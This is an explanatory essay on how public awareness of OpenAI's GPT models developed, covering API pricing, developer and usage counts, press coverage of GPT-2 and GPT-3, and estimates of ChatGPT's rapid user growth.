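| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3 to 6 cents | $30,000 to $60,000 | $11 million to $22 million |

The first row is only a guide, because a customer of this size would have negotiated a price in 2020. The GPT-4 figure depends on the relative lengths of the question and answer, and is close to 6 cents for a short question with a long answer.

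Conversations cost more than single exchanges of the same total length. The model keeps no memory of earlier messages, so the developer's software sends the conversation so far along with every new question. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, the first uses 200, the second 400 and the tenth 2,000. The ten together use

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11,000 tokens,

although the finished conversation is only 2,000 tokens long. That conversation cost 66 cents at the old Davinci price, 22 cents after September 2022 and 2.2 cents with gpt-3.5-turbo. Few free websites could afford to give every visitor 66 cents' worth of conversation, but 2.2 cents is within reach of one that carries advertising or has investors.

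Prices for a given level of ability have kept falling. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, a far stronger model than GPT-3, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 750-word exchange costs at most 0.12 cents, a fiftieth of the old Davinci price.

### Counting apps, words and developers

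OpenAI published few figures on how much people used GPT-3. The most detailed are from March 2021, when OpenAI reported that more than 300 apps were using GPT-3 and that the model was generating 4.5 billion words a day.

The number of apps is a poor measure of audience size, because an app counts once whether it has ten users or a million. The number of words is also hard to convert into a number of people. If a typical user received 1,000 words a day, 4.5 billion words a day would reach 4.5 million people, but if the typical user was an enthusiast who received 10,000, the audience would be 450,000. Some of the text had no readers, because developers run tests and apps such as Philosopher AI generated text in the background to prepare the answer that the visitor saw. Even as one developer's free project, Philosopher AI produced 613 million characters, or roughly 100 million words, in a matter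 of weeks.

OpenAI's counts of developers are just as hard to compare:

- In March 2021, OpenAI reported "tens of thousands of developers", and it used the same phrase in November 2021.
- In September 2023, OpenAI (2023) reported that more than 2 million developers were using its models, including an image generator and a speech recogniser as well as the GPT models.
- In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that 4 million developers "have built with OpenAI".

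The number of developers grew at least 20-fold from 2021 to 2023, but the price cuts and the launch of ChatGPT both came between the two counts, so the figures cannot separate their effects. The apparent doubling from 2023 to 2025 may not be real. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing the 2023 figure as 2 million *weekly* developers, while the 2025 figure seems to include everyone who had ever built something.

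The volume of text grew far more than the number of developers. GPT-3's output in March 2021 comes to about 6 billion tokens a day. By October 2025 the API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, about 1,400 times as much, or somewhat less if the later figure also counts the text that developers send in. Most of that growth came after the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 figure quoted at the same event was 200 million tokens a minute according to Willison's notes and 300 million according to an automatic transcript by Coconote, or 3% to 5% of the 2025 level.

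None of these figures measures public name recognition. Developers presumably knew whose model they were paying for, but there were too few of them to affect a national poll. Even if all 2 million developers in the 2023 count had lived in the United States, they would have made up less than 1% of its adults.

### Products without the GPT name

Far more people used products that developers had built on the models, and most of those products had their own names. The text adventure game AI Dungeon predated the API. Its makers had been running a copy of an earlier model themselves, which IPS News' *OpenAI makes an all-purpose API for its text-based AI capabilities* calls clumsy. The API let them send players' moves to OpenAI instead.

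Writing assistants were the most common new product. By December 2020, Dale had listed several that ran on GPT-3. Copy.ai wrote advertisements from a product description, and OtherSideAI turned a few key points into a full email in the user's style. Kriya.ai charged $9 for 200 messages written for people seeking business contacts. Jasper, which became one of the best known, joined them in 2021 and sold mainly to marketing staff. Nearly all of these tools let the user edit or reject the text before anyone else saw it, a type of design that OpenAI's reviewers considered safer.

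In June 2021, GitHub released a trial version of Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. It ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code. Copilot's users were programmers, who were more likely than most people to read about the model behind it, but the name they saw on the screen was GitHub's.

A few products reached people who had no interest in AI or writing. Fable Studio used GPT-3 to write dialogue for Lucy, a virtual character based on a children's book by Neil Gaiman and Dave McKean. Lucy appeared as a guest at the 2021 Sundance Film Festival. Quizlet used GPT-3 for vocabulary lessons and practice tests, and in March 2023 OpenAI said Quizlet had more than 60 million students. That is the largest audience for any of these early products, but only some of those students would have used a feature that relied on GPT-3. A student doing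 a vocabulary exercise also had little reason to ask what had written it.

The figures for products that came after ChatGPT have the same problem. When OpenAI announced gpt-3.5-turbo, it said that Snapchat, which had just added a chatbot called My AI, had 750 million monthly users. Only subscribers to Snapchat+, the paid version, could use My AI at that point, so the figure describes how many people the chatbot might eventually reach.

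### Whether cheaper access made the public aware

The timing partly supports the claim that price cuts made the public aware of GPT models. OpenAI cut the price of Davinci by two thirds on 1 September 2022, three months before ChatGPT launched. Lower prices could have led developers to build more products, and more people could have come across the technology through them.

People went to OpenAI's own website rather than an outside developer's app, and OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices. The tenfold price cut of March 2023 came three months after ChatGPT opened, too late to have started the surge of public interest. Only developers and their employers saw either price. A cut could reach the public only through products built on the API, and those products rarely mentioned GPT, as the examples above show. Cheaper access could easily have increased use without increasing name recognition.

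Altman's account of the launch also counts against price as the main cause. In early 2023 he said in a Forbes interview, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Talks ChatGPT*, that the model on which ChatGPT was based had been in the API for about ten months. He credited the difference to some extra training to make the model helpful and to the right way of interacting with it. If he is right about the dates, developers could have built something like ChatGPT for most of 2022, and for the last three months they could have done so at a third of the old price. In another interview from that period, *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said he had expected someone else to build it. Altman has an interest in crediting OpenAI's product design, and he didn't mention the company's rules. Until OpenAI relaxed its review, a developer who wanted to offer an open-ended chatbot had to persuade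 reviewers who regarded open-endedness as a risk.

OpenAI's own spending is a better argument that cost mattered. ChatGPT was free to users, so OpenAI paid for every answer, and the efficiency gains that allowed the 2022 price cut would also have made a free service cheaper to run. Philosopher AI is good evidence that cost can stop a free product from spreading. It attracted hundreds of thousands of queries within weeks, and its developer then had to consider charging for it.

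OpenAI's statements allow a rough estimate of the cost at launch. If the 0.2 cents it charged per 1,000 tokens in March 2023 at least covered its costs, and those costs had fallen by 90% since December, then 1,000 tokens cost it no more than 2 cents in December. At that rate, a million 750-word exchanges (about 1,000 tokens each) would have cost OpenAI up to $20,000 a day. The estimate is too low if OpenAI was selling below cost to attract developers.

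OpenAI could have afforded that, and probably three times as much. Microsoft had agreed in 2019 to invest $1 billion in the company, and a million exchanges a day at 6 cents each come to $22 million a year. Cost would have become a serious problem only as the service grew. Ten million exchanges a day would cost $219 million a year at 6 cents each, $73 million at 2 cents and $7.3 million at 0.2 cents. The 90% saving helps explain how OpenAI could keep ChatGPT free as the number of users grew, so that people who heard about it later could try it too. It cannot explain why OpenAI launched ChatGPT or why people first came to it, because the saving came after the launch.

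## News coverage and public exposure before ChatGPT

People who had no access to a GPT model could still read about one. General news outlets covered GPT-2 in February 2019, and the Guardian ran an essay by GPT-3 in 2020. Stories in 2022 covered a Google chatbot and programs that make pictures from written descriptions. These stories reached people well outside the technology industry, but each introduced a different name, and interest appears to have faded between them.

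### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published a technical paper, a small version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared misuse such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it again in six months. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, so it could only hope to gain time.

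The full model was impressive but unreliable. OpenAI had chosen its published samples by hand, and estimated that about half of all attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit produced reasonable text. The model could do poorly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, and they had agreed to publish nothing before a set time. The Next Web attributed the large number of reports on 14 February to this arrangement, which it considered normal practice. More reports followed the next day. The Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) reported that OpenAI thought its software was so good that people might misuse it. BBC News's *Researchers create ‘malicious’ writing AI* (Lee, 2019) also led with the decision to withhold the software. The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s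 text robot ‘malicious’?* relayed a Guardian report, and TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* brought the story to readers of consumer technology news.

OpenAI's announcement does not contain the words "too dangerous". The company's representatives later said they had not known the model to be dangerous, but had not been sure it was safe. The Next Web blamed both OpenAI and journalists for the confusion. It said OpenAI had put two stories into one email, one about a particular model and one about the ethics of publishing such models in general, and journalists had written headlines that were cruder than their articles.

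None of the four headlines mentioned GPT-2. Cockburn, The Week and TechRadar gave the name in the text, where only people who read the article could have seen it. All four stories described OpenAI as backed by Elon Musk, whose name was probably the only one in them that most readers already knew.

### The charge of seeking publicity

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 annoyed many researchers who worked on language. The next day, Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, summarised their two complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019): the model was nothing special, and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to create hype. He agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of the first GPT, but thought the first complaint missed the point because the public cares about what a technology can do, not whether the method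 is new. Every layperson he had spoken to had reacted with "stunned amazement".

Packt Hub, a technical publisher's news site, collected some of the angrier tweets. The machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. Mark Riedl thought the work was good but believed that withholding the model made it look more important than it was. Matt Gardner, another researcher, complained that journalists had seen the results early while no researcher Gardner knew of had seen the large model.

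CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms for publishing research that others could misuse, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. CSET is part of that community, so it is well placed to report its opinion but is not a neutral judge of the decision. Some people closer to the research also supported the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake text had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

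Howard tried to work out what the decision would achieve but did not take a side. Training a copy of GPT-2 in a month would take about 80 graphics processors and cost around $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. Another organisation would therefore probably need at least a couple of months to reproduce the model, which would give everyone else some time to prepare. But Howard most feared governments running disinformation campaigns, which could easily afford $100,000, while small organisations that wanted to study the model or build defences against it could not.

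### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted "staged release", a policy of publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the size of the full model and the May version about a quarter. The August version was about half. OpenAI also let four research institutions study the versions it had not yet published.

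By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET recounts that Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish a copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November partly because of a survey by its partners at Cornell University, in which people rated the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the August version 6.72, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little risk. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it.

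The follow-up work counts against the charge that OpenAI only wanted publicity, since it would hardly have spent nine months on partnerships and technical reports that few newspaper readers would see. But the advance briefing shows that OpenAI did want press coverage, and it had reason to expect that reporters would find the withheld model more interesting than the published one. OpenAI could have both wanted attention and worried about misuse, and nothing in the record rules out either motive.

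OpenAI's monitoring of online forums for plans to misuse GPT-2 also gives some idea of how long the attention lasted. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports some discussion of misuse, mostly among people who understood little about machine learning, and attributes it to the media coverage. The discussion had declined by mid-May, three months after GPT-2 was announced. Forum users with bad intentions are not representative of the public, but they had more reason than most newspaper readers to stay interested.

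The Next Web wrote that the general public "likely still believes" that OpenAI had made a text generator too dangerous to release, but it cited no survey to support this. People may instead have forgotten the story.

### GPT-3 and the Guardian essay

The general press was slower to cover GPT-3 than GPT-2. When OpenAI opened the API in June 2020, it announced nothing as dramatic as its decision about GPT-2, and the excitement in July was mostly among technology workers on Twitter. Strasser (2023), in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, writes that GPT-3 also interested linguists, cognitive scientists and philosophers and received considerable public attention. But Strasser's examples from 2020 are articles in technology magazines and a collection of essays by philosophers, and the readers of both are not typical of the public.

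The clearest case of GPT-3 reaching a general audience was "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?", an opinion piece the Guardian published under GPT-3's byline on 8 September 2020. The editors asked for about 500 words on why people have nothing to fear from AI. GPT-3 produced eight essays, and the editors combined the best parts into one, as they explained in a note below the text.

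The Guardian is free to read and is one of the 18 large news sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, so the essay could reach far more people than the demonstrations on Twitter. It also named GPT-3 more prominently than the 2019 stories had named GPT-2. But readers who went by the headline would have wrongly believed that a robot wrote the essay. Like the demonstrations on Twitter, the essay was selected text rather than a typical result.

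### A "sentient" chatbot and a summer of pictures

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had become convinced that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. Google and most experts rejected his conclusion. According to Strasser, the story made international headlines and prompted many papers. It came closer than any other story before ChatGPT to describing what the public would use that November, a program that could hold a long conversation in fluent, personal language.

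Readers could not try LaMDA, and most of them probably came away from the story wondering whether computers can have feelings. The coverage may have prepared people to be interested in a chatbot they could use, but it did not make the term "GPT" any more familiar.

The image generators were different because people could use them. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and gradually gave people access. Several rivals appeared over the following months, including Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Craiyon, a free website first called DALL-E mini, although OpenAI had not made it. People could see what these programs did from the pictures on social media, without reading about them. Those who noticed where DALL-E 2 came from would have learned OpenAI's name, but they had no particular reason to connect it with a program that writes.

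### Tweets in 14 languages

The best measure of this attention over time is a count of tweets. Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, searched Twitter for the names of twelve AI tools and models from 11 June 2020, the day the GPT-3 API opened, to 2 May 2023. They found 9.2 million tweets, excluding retweets. They then removed tweets that were by or to accounts named after a tool, were dated before a tool's release, or came from accounts that looked automated, and kept only the 14 most common languages. That left 6.9 million tweets from 2.3 million users.

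Twitter discussion of generative AI tools was modest in 2020 and 2021. In English it held steady at about 100 tweets a day until DALL-E 2 appeared in April 2022, when discussion of image generators took off in most of the languages studied. In Japanese the big surge came with Midjourney. The highest daily count for any tool before ChatGPT was about 10,000 tweets, while ChatGPT drew between 10,000 and 100,000 a day.

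The table gives totals to May 2023 for five of the tools, so the figures for the four older ones include five months in which ChatGPT was already drawing attention to AI.

| Tool | Counted from | Tweets kept | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 371,047 | 350 |
| GitHub Copilot | 29 October 2021 | 50,063 | 90 |
| DALL-E | 20 July 2022 | 410,862 | 1,400 |
| Midjourney | 22 August 2022 | 898,784 | 3,500 |
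| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 4,376,767 | 28,400 |

The image generators attracted several times as many tweets a day as GPT-3, and ChatGPT attracted about eight times as many as Midjourney. ChatGPT's launch therefore brought the second large jump in tweets in 2022. Before the first jump, a hundred English tweets a day from June 2020 to early April 2022 added up to about 66,000. If 59% of the tweets about ChatGPT were in English, the same share as in the whole collection, ChatGPT attracted that many English tweets about every four days.

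Several features of the study affect what it can show about the years before ChatGPT:

- The search began in June 2020 and did not include GPT-2 or LaMDA, so it misses two of the stories that reached the general press.
- Some of the release dates are doubtful. Murayama and colleagues list DALL-E under July 2022, although they themselves date DALL-E 2 to April. If they applied their rule strictly, they deleted more than three months of tweets about it, and the rise that spring was steeper than their data show.
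- They checked for automated accounts only among users with more than ten tweets in the collection.
- Their search terms rely on English names and on Wikipedia titles, and may miss what people call a tool in other languages.

More fundamentally, Twitter users are not typical of the public. Murayama and colleagues suggest that the people discussing image generators were mainly enthusiasts and early adopters, while ChatGPT drew in the general public. They infer this from the number and tone of the tweets, not from information about the users. If they are right, the tweet counts overstate how much the wider public noticed image generators in the summer of 2022.

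### Searches for technical terms

Search data from before ChatGPT's launch cover technical terms more than products. Kucharavy and colleagues used Google Trends to track nine such terms from 2013 to early 2023, with software that puts rare and common terms on the same scale. Searches for "large language model" began to rise in late 2021, about a year before the launch. Interest in "conversational agent" became steadier at about the same time. Searches for "fine-tuning", which means training a finished model further for a particular job, had been rising since mid-2020.

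They warn that some of the terms have other meanings that contaminate the results. "Attention" is the worst case because it is both an everyday word and the name of a part of the transformer. They think "transfer learning" and "transformer model" were probably affected too, until about mid-2021. They trust the curve for "large language model" more because the term is more specific.

Even an accurate curve of searches for "large language model" doesn't measure public interest. Someone who had read the Guardian essay would have searched for "GPT-3" or "robot article" instead. Searches for the phrase began to rise around the time OpenAI dropped its waiting list for developers and shortly before researchers started using it much more often in their papers. The searches most likely came from developers, researchers and people who worked with them. Kucharavy and colleagues add that search volume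 tends to follow interest in a technology rather than precede it.

### How much news there was

Ryazanov and colleagues found that the 18 news sites they studied published about 132 articles a month mentioning AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch, or about seven per site. That count covers AI of every kind, and the period includes both the LaMDA story and the boom in image generators. A regular reader of one of these sites could easily have gone through the summer of 2022 without opening an article about a language model. In the six months after the launch, the sites published about 842 articles a month mentioning AI, more than six times as many.

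*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counts headlines about ChatGPT or AI from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT launched. There were 173 in the last eight days of November (about 22 a day), 748 in December (about 24 a day) and 2,716 in February (about 97 a day). Seven of those eight November days came before the launch, so the press was already writing about AI at close to the December rate, and the large increase came in the new year.

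The largest collection of articles on language models themselves is less helpful for the early years. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, gathered 24,827 English-language articles published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023, but their charts over time start with ChatGPT's launch. Early counts would also need careful checking, because some search terms could match unrelated articles. BERT is also a man's name and PaLM a tree, so Xian and colleagues required the company's name to appear as well. Even so, one of their example headlines is about the prefabricated houses that Sears once sold. About an eighth of the collection comes from two services that distribute company press releases, which few members of the public read.

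### Gradual growth or short bursts

Paluch (2026) writes in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* that the first GPT and GPT-3 initially circulated more in technical and specialist contexts. This is close to the view that interest before ChatGPT came in short bursts, mostly within the technology press. Another view is that awareness built up gradually with each news story until ChatGPT. Paluch offers the claim as background and does not count articles about either model.

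The evidence up to early 2022 mostly suggests that awareness was not building up from one story to the next. English tweets on the subject stayed at about 100 a day for nearly two years, and talk of misusing GPT-2 faded within months. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of four American and British outlets in which reporting on AI peaked in 2018 and then declined, despite GPT-2 and GPT-3. They also describe coverage just before ChatGPT as historically high, which is consistent with that decline because coverage had grown enormously in the years before 2018. Only searches for "large language model" rose steadily, and those probably came from specialists.

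Paluch's results contain one hint that GPT-3 affected the general press. In 14,752 American articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", the tone became significantly more negative in the month after GPT-3's release, while the first GPT and ChatGPT had no such effect overall. However, the shift could easily be due to other news from June 2020, when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all stopped or paused sales of face-recognition software to the police amid protests over racism in policing.

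The second account is right about the bursts but wrong that they were confined to the technology press. The BBC, the Independent and the Guardian all have mass audiences, and the LaMDA story was reported around the world. The account also fits 2022 less well than the earlier years, because the image generators raised the level of discussion on Twitter for months rather than days.

Whether the bursts added up depends on what people retained. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four stories (GPT-2, GPT-3, LaMDA and the image generators) reached 20% of adults. If every story reached a random 20%, the share who had come across at least one would be

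1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

If the same people read all four, the figure would be 20%. The truth would lie between the two, probably nearer 20%, because people who follow the news follow it from year to year. Even in the first case, no more than 20% would have come across any given name. So a majority could have had a vague idea that computers were getting good at writing, talking or drawing, while only a small minority could have told a pollster they had heard of GPT-3.

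## The launch of ChatGPT and why it spread

Most people who read about GPT-3 or LaMDA had no way to try them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to anyone with a web browser and an OpenAI account. It had a million users within five days, far more than OpenAI's staff had expected. People have credited its success to better answers, the chat interface, free and open access, and sharing on social media. Because all four came in one product, the only evidence about their separate effects comes from comparisons with other models.

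### What OpenAI released

OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview". Users typed a message into a box, read the reply and could ask a follow-up question. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that the chatbot declined to answer questions about people and current events, replying that it had no internet access.

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's preferences. Trainers first wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with the examples it had used for InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions, and trained the GPT-3.5 model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to produce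 replies that the second model scored highly. It repeated this process several times.

OpenAI listed ChatGPT's faults in its announcement. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but false answers, and it could fail to answer a question worded one way but answer it when it was reworded. It was wordy, and it usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking for clarification. OpenAI invited users to report bad answers and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credit, which was useful mainly to developers.

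### What OpenAI expected

Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT for the MIT Technology Review article *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Inside OpenAI, they had thought of it as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology, and as a way to find its flaws with the public's help. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said they "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". He knew that others had already tried to build many general-purpose chatbots, but a private trial had given the team some confidence. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public.

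OpenAI's team held ChatGPT to the same safety standard as earlier models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said GPT-3.5 was already in use, so the team did not see ChatGPT as a completely new risk. Before the launch, staff and outside groups tried to provoke bad answers from it. Schulman's biggest concern was that the model made things up.

A year after the launch, Willison (2023) quoted an account in which an unnamed employee said that some of the staff who knew about the launch had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was only 100,000. Many employees who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch.

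These accounts all date from after ChatGPT's success, and people may exaggerate their surprise in hindsight. But OpenAI's own statements on launch day were also modest. Altman called ChatGPT an "early demo of what's possible", although he expected language interfaces to become very important eventually. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity* (2023), summarising a Fortune interview, reports that executives described the public release as a last resort after earlier setbacks. If so, the release may have mattered more to OpenAI than the phrase "research preview" suggests.

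### The first million users

OpenAI reported the figure of a million users in five days. The account Willison quoted attributes it to a tweet by the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Altman tweeted the same number. There is little reason to doubt the figure, since OpenAI could count its own accounts. It probably refers to people who had signed up. 문 (2026) describes it that way in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, an article for the South Korean news site iNews24. A count of sign-ups doesn't show how many people came back.

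### The estimate of 100 million

The most famous figure about ChatGPT, 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, is an estimate from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, not from OpenAI. They gave it in a note to clients on 1 February, and Hu (2023) reported it for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. The note relied on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates how many people visit websites. Its data showed an average of about 13 million unique visitors a day to ChatGPT in January, more than double the December level.

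A daily average does not determine a monthly total, because the same people may return. Thirteen million visitors a day for 31 days make 403 million daily visits, counting each visitor once a day. The number of different visitors in the month is

403 million ÷ *d*,

where *d* is the number of days in the month on which the average visitor came.

| Days on which the average visitor came | Different visitors in January |
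|---|---|
| 2 | 202 million |
| 4 | 101 million |
| 8 | 50 million |
| 16 | 25 million |

The UBS figure is therefore consistent with visitors using the site on an average of about four days in the month, which is reasonable for a new website that many people were trying out. Hu does not explain how UBS got from the daily figure to the monthly one. Fortune (2023) and Bhaimiya's *Fastest-growing consumer app in history* do not explain it either, although Bhaimiya's employer, Insider, had seen the UBS note. UBS may have used a monthly figure from Similarweb instead of converting the daily one.

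The daily figure is uncertain. Similarweb has no access to OpenAI's records, so it estimates traffic from samples and other indirect data. Someone who used ChatGPT on a laptop and a phone could count as two visitors, while a family sharing a computer could count as one. Someone who opened the page and left without typing anything would also count. Other companies' browsing data also have gaps. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses records of browsing on home computers and acknowledges that these miss people who use ChatGPT through a phone app.

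Outside estimates can differ widely from a company's own count. In May 2026 the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Google's chatbot Gemini had 662 million monthly users, while Google announced 900 million, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Google and Sensor Tower may count different things, so the gap does not show which number, if either, is wrong.

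UBS's claim of a record is as uncertain as its estimate. Hu reported that TikTok took about nine months from its global launch to reach 100 million users, and Instagram two and a half years. The News in Data used OpenAI's own counts and found that, for roughly the first two and a half years after launch, TikTok had more users than ChatGPT did at the same point. That comparison favors TikTok, because OpenAI counts weekly users while TikTok's figures are monthly, and because TikTok's total includes the users of Musical.ly, an app it absorbed in 2018.

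Later writers have often dropped the qualifications. Hu wrote that ChatGPT "is estimated to have reached" 100 million monthly users, and *Can Grammarly and ChatGPT accelerate language change?* (2025) also calls the figure an estimate, though it credits Reuters instead of UBS. But *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), says that ChatGPT passed 100 million users in two months without calling the figure an estimate. It then lists OpenAI's official weekly counts, so a reader could easily assume that all the figures are of the same kind.

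The UBS estimate is still good evidence that ChatGPT's audience grew enormously. Even if the average visitor came on 16 days in January, about 25 million different people used the site that month, many times the number who had signed up in the first five days. The estimate is much weaker evidence of exactly when the site reached 100 million people.

### OpenAI's weekly counts

OpenAI usually reports weekly users, a stricter measure than monthly users because it leaves out people who used ChatGPT only earlier in the month. The table's counts up to February 2025 and for October 2025 are from 极客公园's list. The July 2025 count is from a study of OpenAI's data, and the 2026 counts are from 문, The News in Data and OpenAI.

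| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| End of 2024 | 300 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| July 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| August 2026 | 1 billion |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The first row provides a check on the UBS estimate. With 13 million visitors a day, ChatGPT had at most 91 million visitors in an average week of January 2023, assuming nobody visited twice. It therefore had fewer than 100 million weekly users at the time, though it may have had 100 million monthly users, as UBS estimated. Treating that monthly estimate as equivalent to the November 2023 figure of 100 million weekly users would wrongly suggest that ChatGPT did not grow between January and November.

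Growth slowed in late 2025 and then picked up. 문 reports that OpenAI missed an internal target of a billion users by the end of 2025, and blames competition from Google and Anthropic. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had reached more than a billion "active" users. It did not specify whether they were active weekly or monthly in the statement quoted in the Norwegian news agency NTB's report *OpenAI har bikket én milliard brukere*. The News in Data dates the first billion *weekly* users to August.

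The latest count is from 29 September 2026, when OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". The word "collective" may mean that the figure includes other products besides ChatGPT. But Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT itself had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion in two months, which suggests that the figure covers ChatGPT alone.

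*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of who these users are. The study uses OpenAI's own records and found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. It also analysed 1.5 million conversations to see what people used ChatGPT for. OpenAI describes the study as a joint project of its economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming. OpenAI has an interest in the results, but no outsider has comparable data. The study covers only consumer accounts, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT through an employer's business plan.

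ChatGPT's first users were unrepresentative of the public. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that about 80% of weekly users in early 2023 had typically male first names, based on a classification by Deming and other researchers. Chatterji and colleagues found that this gap later narrowed dramatically and that use grew faster in lower-income countries. The early surge therefore probably began among people much like those who already followed technology news, then spread to the rest of the population.

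### Four explanations for the spread

The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT gave better answers. OpenAI's announcement compared its response with InstructGPT's on a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to visit. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then imagined what he would have made of the modern country. OpenAI chose the example, but Fedus also told Heaven that adding conversations to the training data had a big positive effect.

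Schulman gave more weight to the interface, saying that ChatGPT's raw abilities, as measured by standard tests, did not differ substantially from those of its predecessors, but that it was "more accessible and usable". A person who gets a poor answer in a chat can explain what was wrong with it and try again. The original GPT-3 only continued a piece of text, so newcomers had to learn how to write an opening that would produce the result they wanted. InstructGPT already followed plain instructions, but OpenAI had not trained it on conversations. The two explanations overlap, because standard tests mostly consist of single questions and could easily miss an improvement in how well a model handles a vague request or a correction.

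Free access and open sign-up are a third explanation, and sharing on social media is a fourth. Schulman recalled that his Twitter feed filled with screenshots of ChatGPT in the days after the launch. Conversations work well as screenshots because they show both what the user asked and what the program wrote. But GPT-3's results had also spread on Twitter in July 2020 without attracting the general public.

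ChatGPT's makers did not claim to know why it had spread. Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working on making models do what users want, told Heaven, "I would love to understand better what's driving all of this."

### Comparisons with other models

Leike, like Altman, said that the same basic models had been in OpenAI's paid API for most of a year before ChatGPT, yet hardly anyone outside the technology industry took notice. If the models were much the same, ChatGPT's interface and price seem to have mattered more to its spread than the model's abilities.

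Price is a weaker explanation than it seems, though, because the public could already try GPT-3.5 for free in a browser before ChatGPT existed. In 2022 OpenAI gave each new API account $18 of free credit, which lasted three months. At the September 2022 price of 2 cents per 1,000 tokens, that paid for 900 exchanges of 750 words each. Account holders could also use a web page called the Playground to type a prompt and read the result without writing any code. Few people outside the industry had reason to do so, because OpenAI presented the Playground as a tool for developers and, as Heaven notes, had not pitched any of these models to the public. The comparison therefore suggests that the interface and the way OpenAI presented ChatGPT mattered more than the price. Free use with no credit to run out probably did more to keep people using ChatGPT than to get them to try it once.

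VentureBeat reported that OpenAI released another model, davinci-003, in the same week as ChatGPT. It was a GPT-3.5 model for the API, also trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The public was in the same mood after a summer of image generators, but davinci-003 attracted only developers. Neither timing nor that training method alone can therefore explain ChatGPT's success.

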